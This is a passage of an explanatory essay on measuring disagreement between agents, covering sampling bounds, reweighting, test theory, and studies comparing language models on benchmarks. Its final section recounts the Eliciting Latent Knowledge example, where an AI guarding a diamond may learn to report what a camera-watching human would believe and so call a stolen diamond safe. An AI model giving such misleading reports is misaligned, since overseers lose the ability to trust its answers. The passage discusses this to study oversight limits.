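Suppose we draw question i with probability wᵢ, its target weight. For example, if the simplicity weights described earlier already add up to 1, we can draw a question by tossing a fair coin until the results form a codeword.

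The distance between two agents on the drawn question is a random number between 0 and 1, and its expected value is Σ wᵢdᵢ, the disagreement score D. So we can draw n questions independently, average the distances, and use the average as an estimate of D. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often the average will be far off:

P(|average − D| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

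The right-hand side is no greater than δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ε = 0.05 and a 5% risk of exceeding it, this gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 draws are enough. The number of possible questions doesn't appear in the formula because each draw can move the average by at most 1/n, whether it comes from a thousand questions or infinitely many.

Reducing the margin takes many more draws than reducing the risk. Cutting the risk to 0.1% takes 1,521 draws, while cutting the margin to 0.01 takes 18,445. To find out which of two agents is closer to a third, we can ask all three the same questions and average the difference between the two distances. That difference ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single distance, so we need four times as many draws (2,952) for the same margin.

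We can also estimate the score without asking every question on the finite list that carries nearly all the weight. When each weight was 99.9999% of the one before, it took 4.6 million questions to reach 99% of the total, but 738 draws are enough to estimate the score to within 0.05. With Walsh's weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about half of the 738 draws would be the first question, and the draws would typically include only about ten different questions. In that case it's simpler to ask the first ten questions and add up their weighted distances, which leaves out less than 0.1% of the weight.

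The guarantee requires that the agents' credences don't depend on which questions are drawn. It fails for two students who saw the exam paper beforehand and agreed on their answers. It still holds when the answers to many questions depend on a single event, such as a war, because the credences are fixed and only the draw is random.

### What 738 agreements can hide

Suppose we make 738 draws and the agents agree exactly on all of them. If the questions on which they disagree have a combined weight of p, the probability of missing them all is (1 − p)^738. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%, so 0.4% is the 95% upper bound on p. It is also an upper bound on D, because no distance exceeds 1. Dividing 3 by the number of draws is a quick way to get the same figure.

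Two agents' credences seldom match exactly, so we might instead count only gaps above 0.05 as disagreements. If we find none in 738 draws, we can be 95% confident that questions with larger gaps have at most 0.4% of the weight. D is then at most about 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.05, or 0.054.

If a class of questions has 0.1% of the weight, the probability that 738 draws include no question from it is 0.999^738, or about 0.48. It would take 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For a class with a millionth of the weight, it would take about three million.

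If the class really deserves only 0.1% of the weight, missing it can change the score by at most 0.001, so the test still estimates the score accurately. But the test doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular question. A patient who hears that two doctors agreed on 738 random medical questions could be wrong to conclude that they agree about whether her drug is poisonous. The test also can't put a limit below 1 on the largest gap, since the doctors could disagree completely about one question with hardly any weight.

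We can sample a class of questions separately if it worries us, but only if we have thought of it in advance. For example, we could draw 100 questions about dangerous drugs and 638 about everything else, average the distances in each group, and combine the two averages with weights of 0.001 and 0.999. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can use the 100 questions to estimate the doctors' disagreement about dangerous drugs to within 0.14 with 95% confidence.

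### Reusing old answers with new weights

Often the answers already exist, but whoever collected them used a sampling weighting s that differs from our target w. As the previous discussion of test questions mentioned, we can correct for this by multiplying each distance by uᵢ = wᵢ/sᵢ. The correction has a cost, because a few questions may end up with most of the weight. A common way to express the cost is the effective sample size:

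n_eff = (Σ uᵢ)² / Σ uᵢ²

where both sums run over the questions drawn. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is just the number of draws. If one weight is far larger than the others, n_eff is close to 1.

The examiner took half of the questions from common illnesses and half from rare ones, when the target was 80% and 20%. The examiner should therefore give each question about a common illness a weight of 1.6 and each question about a rare one a weight of 0.4. With 50 questions of each kind, the corrected score is 0.18, which is the correct value. The effective number of questions, n_eff, is 100²/136, or about 74, so the weighting loses about a quarter of the test's effective size.

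The loss can be much worse. Suppose a test for general practice has 990 questions about common illnesses and 10 about rare ones, in proportion to their sampling probabilities, and a specialist clinic wants to give the two groups equal weight. Each common-illness question then gets a weight of about 0.505 and each rare-illness question a weight of 50, so half of the corrected score depends on ten questions, and n_eff is about 40.

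The effective sample size can also be at its maximum when the sample misses an important group entirely. If rare illnesses had half of the target weight but a sampling probability of 0.1%, 738 draws would include no questions on them about half the time. All the weights in such a sample would be equal, so n_eff would be 738, its maximum.

If the sample could never have included a question, then sᵢ = 0 and there is no weight to use. We can only allow for the worst case. In the earlier example of a one-year forecasting tournament, half of the target weight was on long-range questions that the tournament couldn't include. Two analysts who differed by 0.05 on the other questions could have had an overall score anywhere from 0.025 to 0.525.

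Sometimes we don't know the exact weights but can say that no question is too badly under-represented. Suppose wᵢ/sᵢ is at most κ for every question. Then

D_w = Σ wᵢdᵢ ≤ Σ κsᵢdᵢ = κD_s

So true disagreement under the target weighting is at most κ times true disagreement under the sampling weighting. If D_s is 1% and κ is 20, D_w is at most 20%. It reaches 20% if, for example, the agents disagree completely about a class of questions that has 1% of the weight under s and 20% under w, and agree about everything else.

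A test only estimates D_s, so sampling error adds to this. Suppose two agents give yes-or-no answers, so each distance is 0 or 1, and they disagree on 7 of 738 draws, or just under 1%. The 95% upper bound on D_s is about 1.8%, so with κ = 20 the bound on D_w is about 36%. If they had agreed on every draw, the bound on D_w would still be about 8%.

The bound is useful only when κ is modest. If two programming languages have 20-bit interpreters for each other, the weights they give the same question can differ by a factor of about a million. A test based on one language's weights would then provide practically no information about agreement under the other's.

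### Is there a population of test questions?

All of this requires a way to draw questions at random. Psychologists who build tests have argued about whether this is possible. They wanted to know what a score on 50 questions shows about all the questions the test left out.

One answer is that the questions are a sample from a larger domain. Robert Tryon defended this view in 1957, treating a person's true score as the average they would get over the whole domain. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues then reinterpreted test reliability theory as a theory of how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues gave the approach its standard form, which they called generalizability theory.

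Its simplest version splits person i's score on item j into four parts:

xᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + hⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the overall average, aᵢ is how far this person is above or below it, hⱼ is how easy the item is, and eᵢⱼ is how much better or worse the person does on this item than the other parts would predict. If everyone answers the same n items, differences in easiness affect everyone equally and don't change the ranking. The remaining error has a variance of σₑ²/n. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in people's average scores that reflects real differences between them:

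σₐ² / (σₐ² + σₑ²/n)

For example, if σₐ² is 0.01 and σₑ² is 0.19, the coefficient is 0.34 with 10 items, 0.72 with 50 and 0.91 with 200.

We can use the same model for agreement by replacing each person with a pair of agents and each score with the distance between their answers. A pair's disagreement score is then its average distance over the universe of questions, with each question weighted by its probability of being drawn. A coefficient of 0.91 would mean that another test drawn the same way would probably rank the pairs similarly, but not that either test used the right weights.

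The error term can be large in practice. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter studied tests in which people carry out tasks instead of choosing answers. They found that measuring primary-school mathematics and science reliably takes many tasks, as does measuring job performance in the military. Scores also depended on the method of assessment, so the investigator has to decide which methods, as well as which tasks, belong in the universe.

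In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2025) describes an investigator, Smith, who wants to assess writing and has to decide which essay prompts and raters she would accept. Brennan points out that her answer depends on whom she intends to test. A prompt that suits university students may be useless for ten-year-olds.

Jane Loevinger raised a more basic objection in 1965. A population can be infinite, but some principle must determine what belongs to it and let us list its members, given enough time. She thought no such principle exists for test items in general. If she is right, no one can draw items at random, and calling a test a random sample is misleading.

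Her objection doesn't apply to every subject. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a computer can pick 50 of them at random. According to the testing company Caveon, Frederic Lord in 1955 called test forms "randomly parallel" if their items were random samples from a common population, and in 1968 H. G. Osburn proposed "universe-defined" tests, which draw their items at random from a well-defined universe.

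McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends infinite domains as the foundation of most test theory but accepts that they don't always exist. Vocabulary and arithmetic come close to having them. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine items, and one on the keys of Haydn's can have 104, which may be near enough to infinity. For other subjects, McDonald suggests asking whether we can see how to write one more item of the same kind, but he warns that even if we can, it isn't clearly safe to assume that we could go on forever.

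Even with a clear domain, writing items is different from drawing them at random. McDonald suspects that writers usually produce their best items first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and start to fall into separate groups. If so, the first 50 items are a biased sample of the first 500, and Hoeffding's inequality does not bound that bias.

Test developers often rely on expert judgement instead. In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick reports Cronbach's view that if experts judge the items to be representative of a well-defined domain, we may treat someone's answers as a sample of the answers they would give to the rest. Fitzpatrick thinks this provides some basis for the inference, but adds that the inference can be wrong and that it is wise to check it against data. For example, an algebra test that covers logarithms but leaves out trigonometry gives us less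 reason to draw conclusions about algebra as a whole. Experts can notice the gap, but we can't calculate a margin of error from their approval.

I think Loevinger's objection is correct for most subjects where we would want to compare beliefs. We could write a code for a limited set of questions and draw from it by tossing coins, but it's hard to see how anyone could do this for everything a doctor ought to know. In such cases, the 738 questions support a precise claim only about the collection we drew them from.

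### Inferring a trait instead of an average

Item response theory tries to avoid the need for a random sample. It treats answers as evidence about an underlying trait, such as ability in arithmetic, and models how the trait affects the answer to each item. A common version gives person i the following probability of answering item j correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the person's level of the trait, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates people above that difficulty from people below it. Psychologists estimate aⱼ and bⱼ from the answers of many people.

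The appeal is that the choice of items should no longer bias the result. If every aⱼ is 1, someone with θ = 1 will get about 73% of items right when their difficulty is 0, and about 27% when it is 2. Both percentages imply θ = 1 once we account for the difficulties. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* compares this to gluing three 12-inch rulers together to make a yardstick, which doesn't change anyone's height, and calls for measurements of ability that are just as independent of the items used.

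This independence depends on several assumptions:

- A single trait (or a small number, in more complex versions) accounts for whatever the answers have in common.
- Among people with the same level of the trait, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. This is called local independence.
- The probability of a correct answer rises with the trait along a curve of the assumed shape.
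- Each item's a and b are the same for everyone who takes the test.

Local independence rules out some of the padding described earlier. If we ask whether the dog bit someone over 80 centimetres tall, then over 81 and so on, one answer nearly determines the next, however much the neighbours know about dogs. Treating these as 98 independent pieces of evidence would make our estimate of θ seem far more precise than it is.

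The assumption of a single trait may be harder to defend. One doctor may be excellent on heart disease and poor on infections, and another the reverse. A model with only one trait could give both the same θ, hiding the difference. We can check whether one trait fits the questions we asked, but even if it does, it may not fit the others.

McDonald shows mathematically that one short test can be extended in two ways that each fit a single trait when analysed with the original items, yet measure different things. Let ρ² be the share of variation in the trait that the original items account for. Scores on the two extended tests can then correlate as low as 2ρ² − 1, even if both tests are infinitely long. If ρ² is 0.8, for example, the correlation can be as low as 0.6. McDonald doesn't know how to write items that would produce this result deliberately, so it may be rare, but we can't rule it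 out from the original items alone.

Researchers also disagree about what the trait is. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that these models make sense only if we are realists about traits, meaning that we think they exist whether or not anyone measures them. McDonald thinks that a trait is just what a person's scores would approach if we kept adding items from the domain. He argues that without this definition, nothing determines whether a longer test still measures the same thing.

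Loevinger's objection still applies to item response theory if McDonald is right that the theory needs a defined domain. If it can do without one, as Borsboom and his co-authors argue, we instead need a reason to believe that a real trait causes the answers. Such a trait is plausible for arithmetic, but much less so for all of someone's opinions about medicine, history and the weather.

The two approaches support different claims about questions we haven't asked. With random sampling, we can estimate the average over the whole population of questions, with a known margin of error and without assuming anything about how the answers are related. But we learn nothing definite about any single question we didn't ask. With item response theory, we can predict how someone will do on a question they haven't seen, but only if the model holds and other people's answers have already given us its a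 and b. For a question that no one has answered, we would have to guess its difficulty from its content.

Neither approach removes the need for weights. To turn a trait into an expected score on the whole subject, we have to average the predicted probabilities over some list of questions, and the result depends on how much each question counts.

Equal ability, like equal accuracy, doesn't imply agreement. Suppose two people have the same θ, make independent errors, and each have a 73% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. They give the same answer about 61% of the time. A test that measured their abilities perfectly would find no difference between them, even though they disagree on about two questions in five.

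## What do comparisons of AI systems on test questions show?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are easier to compare than people because researchers can put the same ten thousand questions to hundreds of models, and some public leaderboards publish every answer. The questions usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and most benchmarks count every question equally. Most studies look only at which answers the models choose, not at how confident the models are, so their measures are cruder than the disagreement score.

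### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Two models that are each right on 90% of questions must give the same answer on at least 80% of them, because their errors can affect at most 20%. Raw agreement therefore tells us a lot about accuracy and little else. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

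κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

On a multiple-choice question, each model gives every option a probability. To get c_obs, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products and average over all questions. This is how often the models would pick the same option if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The other term, c_exp, is the same figure for two imaginary models that err independently and have no favourite wrong options. If the real models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has k options, then

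c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose c_obs is 0.70 and each question has ten options. If each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.8, c_exp is 0.64 and κ is 0.16. If that average is 0.5, c_exp is 0.28 and κ is 0.58.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models and two collections of questions, MMLU-Pro (which covers 14 fields) and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher values of κ on both collections and on the separate categories within each.

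Two models can have a κ of 0 even when their credences are identical. Suppose every question has two options, and both models always give 0.7 to the right one and 0.3 to the wrong one. Their disagreement score is 0, the best possible, but c_obs and c_exp are both 0.58, so κ is also 0. This happens because CAPA measures whether two models' answers coincide more often than expected from their accuracy, not how close their credences are.

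κ can also rise because both models find the same questions hard. Suppose half of the two-option questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and the other half so hard that both guess. Each model is right 75% of the time, so c_exp is 0.625. They agree on all the easy questions and half of the hard ones, so c_obs is 0.75 and κ is one third, although they share no misconceptions. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend in similarity with accuracy. Difficulty could still explain part of the level of κ.

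Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. In this study, each of the nine models used as graders gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and marks remained for all nine graders after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

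### Making the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only the questions both got wrong. They used two leaderboards and a set of job applications.

| Questions | Models | Number of items | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
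| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the job applications, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues measured each model's error as its rating minus a human's, and again the errors correlated strongly between models. In all three data sets, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the strangest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

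The results held across question sets, but these sets are less varied than they look. The questions on both leaderboards came from the MMLU family of tests, as did those in one of the two collections that Goel and colleagues used.

This measure also uses a different set of questions for each pair of models, because it includes only those that both get wrong. As models improve, a growing proportion of these questions may have a mistake in the answer key. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions with an earlier quality check, which had flagged 374 of them (6.25%).

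Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 6.25% of four-option questions, and that two models make real errors independently, choosing at random among the wrong options. If each model is really wrong 40% of the time, they agree on about 38% of the questions on which both are marked wrong, not far above the 33% expected by chance. If each is really wrong only 10% of the time, they agree on about 80%, because most of their shared "errors" are correct answers to questions with a wrong key. Agreement on errors would therefore rise steeply with accuracy even if the models had no misconception in common. Not every flagged question has a wrong key, so this probably overstates the effect, but it could account for some of the trend. Something similar could happen with the résumés, where any quirk in a human's rating enters the errors of both models.

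A follow-up by Tieman and Markou (2026), *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allows for some of this. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each model every question five times. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They set the chance level by checking how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer as one another on each question. A question that leads every model to the same wrong answer, or a mistake in the answer key, therefore raises the chance level too. CAPA instead treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen.

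On average, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected by chance. But the calculation uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score doesn't separate failing on the same questions from choosing the same wrong answers.

Shared errors limit what we can gain by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

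### How close are the models' credences?

Multiple-choice answers leave out most of what a credence function contains. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked for probabilities instead. Three now-superseded models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts didn't reveal them. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

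The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion seems too strong, because both models' errors contain the same outcome and will correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 but no connection with each other or with the events. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. (If researchers calculate the human figure in the same way, this effect raises it too, so the difference between models and humans may still be real.)

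The disagreement score doesn't have this problem. When we subtract one model's error from another's, the outcome cancels and leaves the difference between their credences:

(p − o) − (q − o) = p − q

We can therefore calculate the disagreement score from the figures Spiro reports. Subtracting the square of a model's average error from its average Brier score gives the variance of its errors, and the correlations show how two models' errors vary together. With squared differences and equal weights, the score is about 0.060 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.084 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.087 for Claude and Gemini. These scores correspond to typical gaps of 25 to 29 percentage points, which are hard to explain as noise around a single shared forecast.

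A correlation can also depend heavily on a few questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities, some of them astronomically large or small, and measured errors in powers of ten. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83. Reducing the influence of the extreme quantities, while keeping the same models and answers, lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.67.

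### Rankings under other weights

A benchmark's makers choose weights when they decide how many questions of each kind to include. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, illustrate this with a test of 12 questions, seven about mathematics. A model that is good at mathematics ranks first, but can lose that place if the seven questions count for less. They then reweighted the questions in four real benchmarks, for example by giving less weight to questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. This changed scores by up to 10% and moved one model five places in a ranking of 14. The models they used are now old, but the method works for any set of published answers.

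*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists results for 39 models on a software engineering test (SWE) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows combined scores for six of these models under different weightings of the two tests.

| Model | SWE | GPQA | 90% SWE, 10% GPQA | Equal weights | 10% SWE, 90% GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 74.1 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
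| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 78 | 80 | 83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 68.0 | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | 59.4 | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 45 | 59 | 73 |

DeepSeek-V3 ranks fifth with equal weights, last when software engineering has 90% of the weight, and third when science has 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 outranks the older Sonnet 4.5 only if software engineering has more than about 79% of the weight. A software company and a chemistry department could both be right to rank these models differently.

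Weights can also change how models compare when researchers measure agreement instead of accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three language tasks. On MNLI-m, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Grok 4.6 had the lowest agreement with the humans, at 59.7% against an average of 66.0%. On αNLI, which asks for the more plausible explanation of some events, it had the highest, at 93.5% against an average of 90.6%. If we combine these two tasks, Grok agrees with the humans more than the average model does only when αNLI has more than about 68% of the weight.

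A model sometimes has no stable answer to a question, though any choice of weights assumes that it does. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested claims about which country's values a model shares. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the format, for example by reversing options that ran from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or by asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, countries typically differed by 0.114, and changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Reversing the options might therefore change whether a model appears closer to Japan or to Brazil.

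Khan and colleagues also checked whether agreement on some values predicts agreement on others. They used a survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to uncertainty. When they grouped countries and models using only some of the dimensions, the groups were close to random and depended strongly on which dimensions they used. Reporting agreement on two dimensions as overall cultural agreement therefore gives the other four no weight.

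### Why the weights often matter less than they could

Many comparisons between models, however, come out the same whatever the weights. The six models in the table and five others from the same source (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V2.5 and GPT-4o) form 55 pairs. In 45 of these, one model does better on both software engineering and science, so it ranks higher however we weight the two tests. If the tests were unrelated, we would expect this in only about half of the pairs. Both Opus models beat the other nine on both tests, so they take the top two places under any weighting.

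One explanation is that a model's overall skill affects its answers to almost everything. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for other patterns in the answers of 24 models, such as groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together because they need the same knowledge. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali corrected for this preference, the remaining patterns were barely detectable. If other benchmarks are similar, a ranking of models by accuracy shouldn't depend much on which of their questions we draw.

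Difficulty is also fairly stable across generations of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated how hard each question was for 99 older models and again for 606 newer ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. Random error in the estimates would have limited it to about 0.97 even if difficulty had not changed.

Rewording the questions seems to affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may be reasonable for comparing models but overestimate their absolute performance.

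There is some evidence that similarity between models also carries over from one set of questions to another. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar two models' answers were by how much the answers helped a compression program to shorten each other, adjusting for which characters they contained. Models with less similar answers also shared fewer errors on all of the ten benchmarks, none of which included these prompts, after controls for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. But the average rank correlation was only −0.22, and it varied by benchmark, reaching −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Similarity on one set of questions therefore helps only a little in predicting similarity on another.

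Benchmarks are more useful for ranking models by skill than for measuring how far they agree, because equally skilled models can get different questions wrong. Grok's results also show that a model can be unusually close to people on one task and unusually far from them on another.

### What formal accounts take as given

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) tries to define agreement between people and AI systems mathematically before choosing any test. It considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective has a finite set of possible states of the world and a function f that gives every state a value between 0 and 1, such as how harmful a certain reply would be. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. Two agents agree on an objective if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their expected values of f differ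 by at most ε. The group agrees only when every pair of agents agrees on every objective.

Earlier theorems about agreement often assumed a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities and differs only in what they have learned since. Nayebi drops this assumption, which is hardly realistic for a person and an AI system. The cost of reaching agreement can still be high. In the worst case, the agents have to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

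M N² log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The minimum applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values at once is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives first.

Like the largest gap, this framework avoids averaging only by taking a list as given, here the M objectives. The tolerances also act partly as weights. Each objective has its own ε, and because expected values lie between 0 and 1, an ε close to 1 lets two agents differ about that objective by almost any amount.

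Two agents can also satisfy the definition while disagreeing about what is happening. Suppose f is 1 if a patient will recover and 0 if not. One doctor is certain that the patient has a mild infection, the other is certain that she has a mild allergy, and both expect her to recover. They agree exactly on f, but the total variation distance between their beliefs is 1. Ignoring their disagreement may be fine if only recovery matters, but not if someone has to choose a drug.

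Nayebi also shows that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling can miss rare cases on which they disagree, just as random test questions can. He advises concentrating on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety. This amounts to weighting by stakes, and users of the framework must decide which parts those are.

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), Kierans and colleagues also base their misalignment score on particular problem areas, so the score depends on which areas someone includes.

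A third approach works with ordinary advice instead of fixed options. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, took 3,023 personal dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which guests advise listeners. One language model extracts every suggested course of action from two pieces of advice, and another decides which suggestions match. The researchers then calculate two figures:

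- Stated agreement is the number of matching suggestions on which both advisers take the same side, divided by the total number of suggestions in both lists.
- Explicit agreement is the proportion of matching suggestions on which they take the same side.

Suppose two advisers make five suggestions each. They address three topics in common but take opposite sides on one of them. Stated agreement is 2/10 and explicit agreement is 2/3. If one adviser adds five more suggestions that the other never mentions, stated agreement falls to 2/15 and explicit agreement stays the same. Two identical lists of five have a stated agreement of 5/10, because the denominator counts each suggestion once for each list, so this figure is not a percentage of the maximum.

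This method can compare any two agents, human or artificial, without fitting their views to a questionnaire. It still needs a set of dilemmas and a rule for deciding when two suggestions are the same. Models agreed with the radio panel more on some topics, such as conflicts with neighbours, so a different mix of topics would give a different overall level of agreement. Kostiuk and colleagues point out that the programme's editors may have preferred entertaining dilemmas to common ones, and that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air.

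### Questions that people can't check

Benchmarks need questions with known answers, or at least answers that someone can grade. This excludes some of the questions on which we most want to know an AI system's beliefs.

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about whether the diamond is safe. Rewarding answers that people judge to be correct could train the system to report what it knows, or to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. Both kinds of system give the same answers as long as the cameras show what is happening. If a thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that nothing looks wrong, the first kind answers that the diamond is gone and the second answers that it is safe.

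No test made up of questions whose answers people can check will distinguish the two systems, however many questions it has. If such questions carry 70% of the target weight and the systems agree on all of them, the overall disagreement score could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. We can't narrow this range by assuming that checkable questions are typical. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones.

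High agreement with people could even be a bad sign here. The system that predicts what people would say agrees with them on every question, including those they get wrong, such as the one about the stolen diamond. The system that reports the information it has agrees with them less because it answers those questions correctly.

The limit applies to finding out whether a system is right, or whether it says what it knows, but we can still compare two systems' answers. If we had both of these systems, we could ask each about the diamond and see that their answers differ, without knowing which to believe. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked several models to predict global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027. All of them predicted higher emissions than in 2025, but the size of the predicted increase varied substantially. If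 the only question had been whether emissions would rise, their answers would have agreed perfectly.

Models can also differ widely when the question has no agreed answer. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared scores that models from OpenAI and Google gave to the same texts. The scores agreed most on whether the tone was positive or negative, less on how clearly managers expressed themselves, and least on how specific the text was. Replacing the models with newer ones raised the correlation on one of these measures from 0.37 to 0.61, still well below 1.

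When models agree on such questions, the reason may be a shared mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models grading written work agreed with one another more than with human graders, and that this held for two different kinds of model. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models shared training biases, read the instructions too literally, or lacked conventions that the human graders had never written down.

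Models can agree more with each other without agreeing less with people, though. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement with readers had grown by a similar factor when the researchers measured it directly, although an earlier version of the paper had concluded that more capable models were converging on each other but not on human readers. The researchers can't say whether the newer models agree more because they are newer, since most of the 2026 models were closed systems from leading companies and most of the 2024 models were not.
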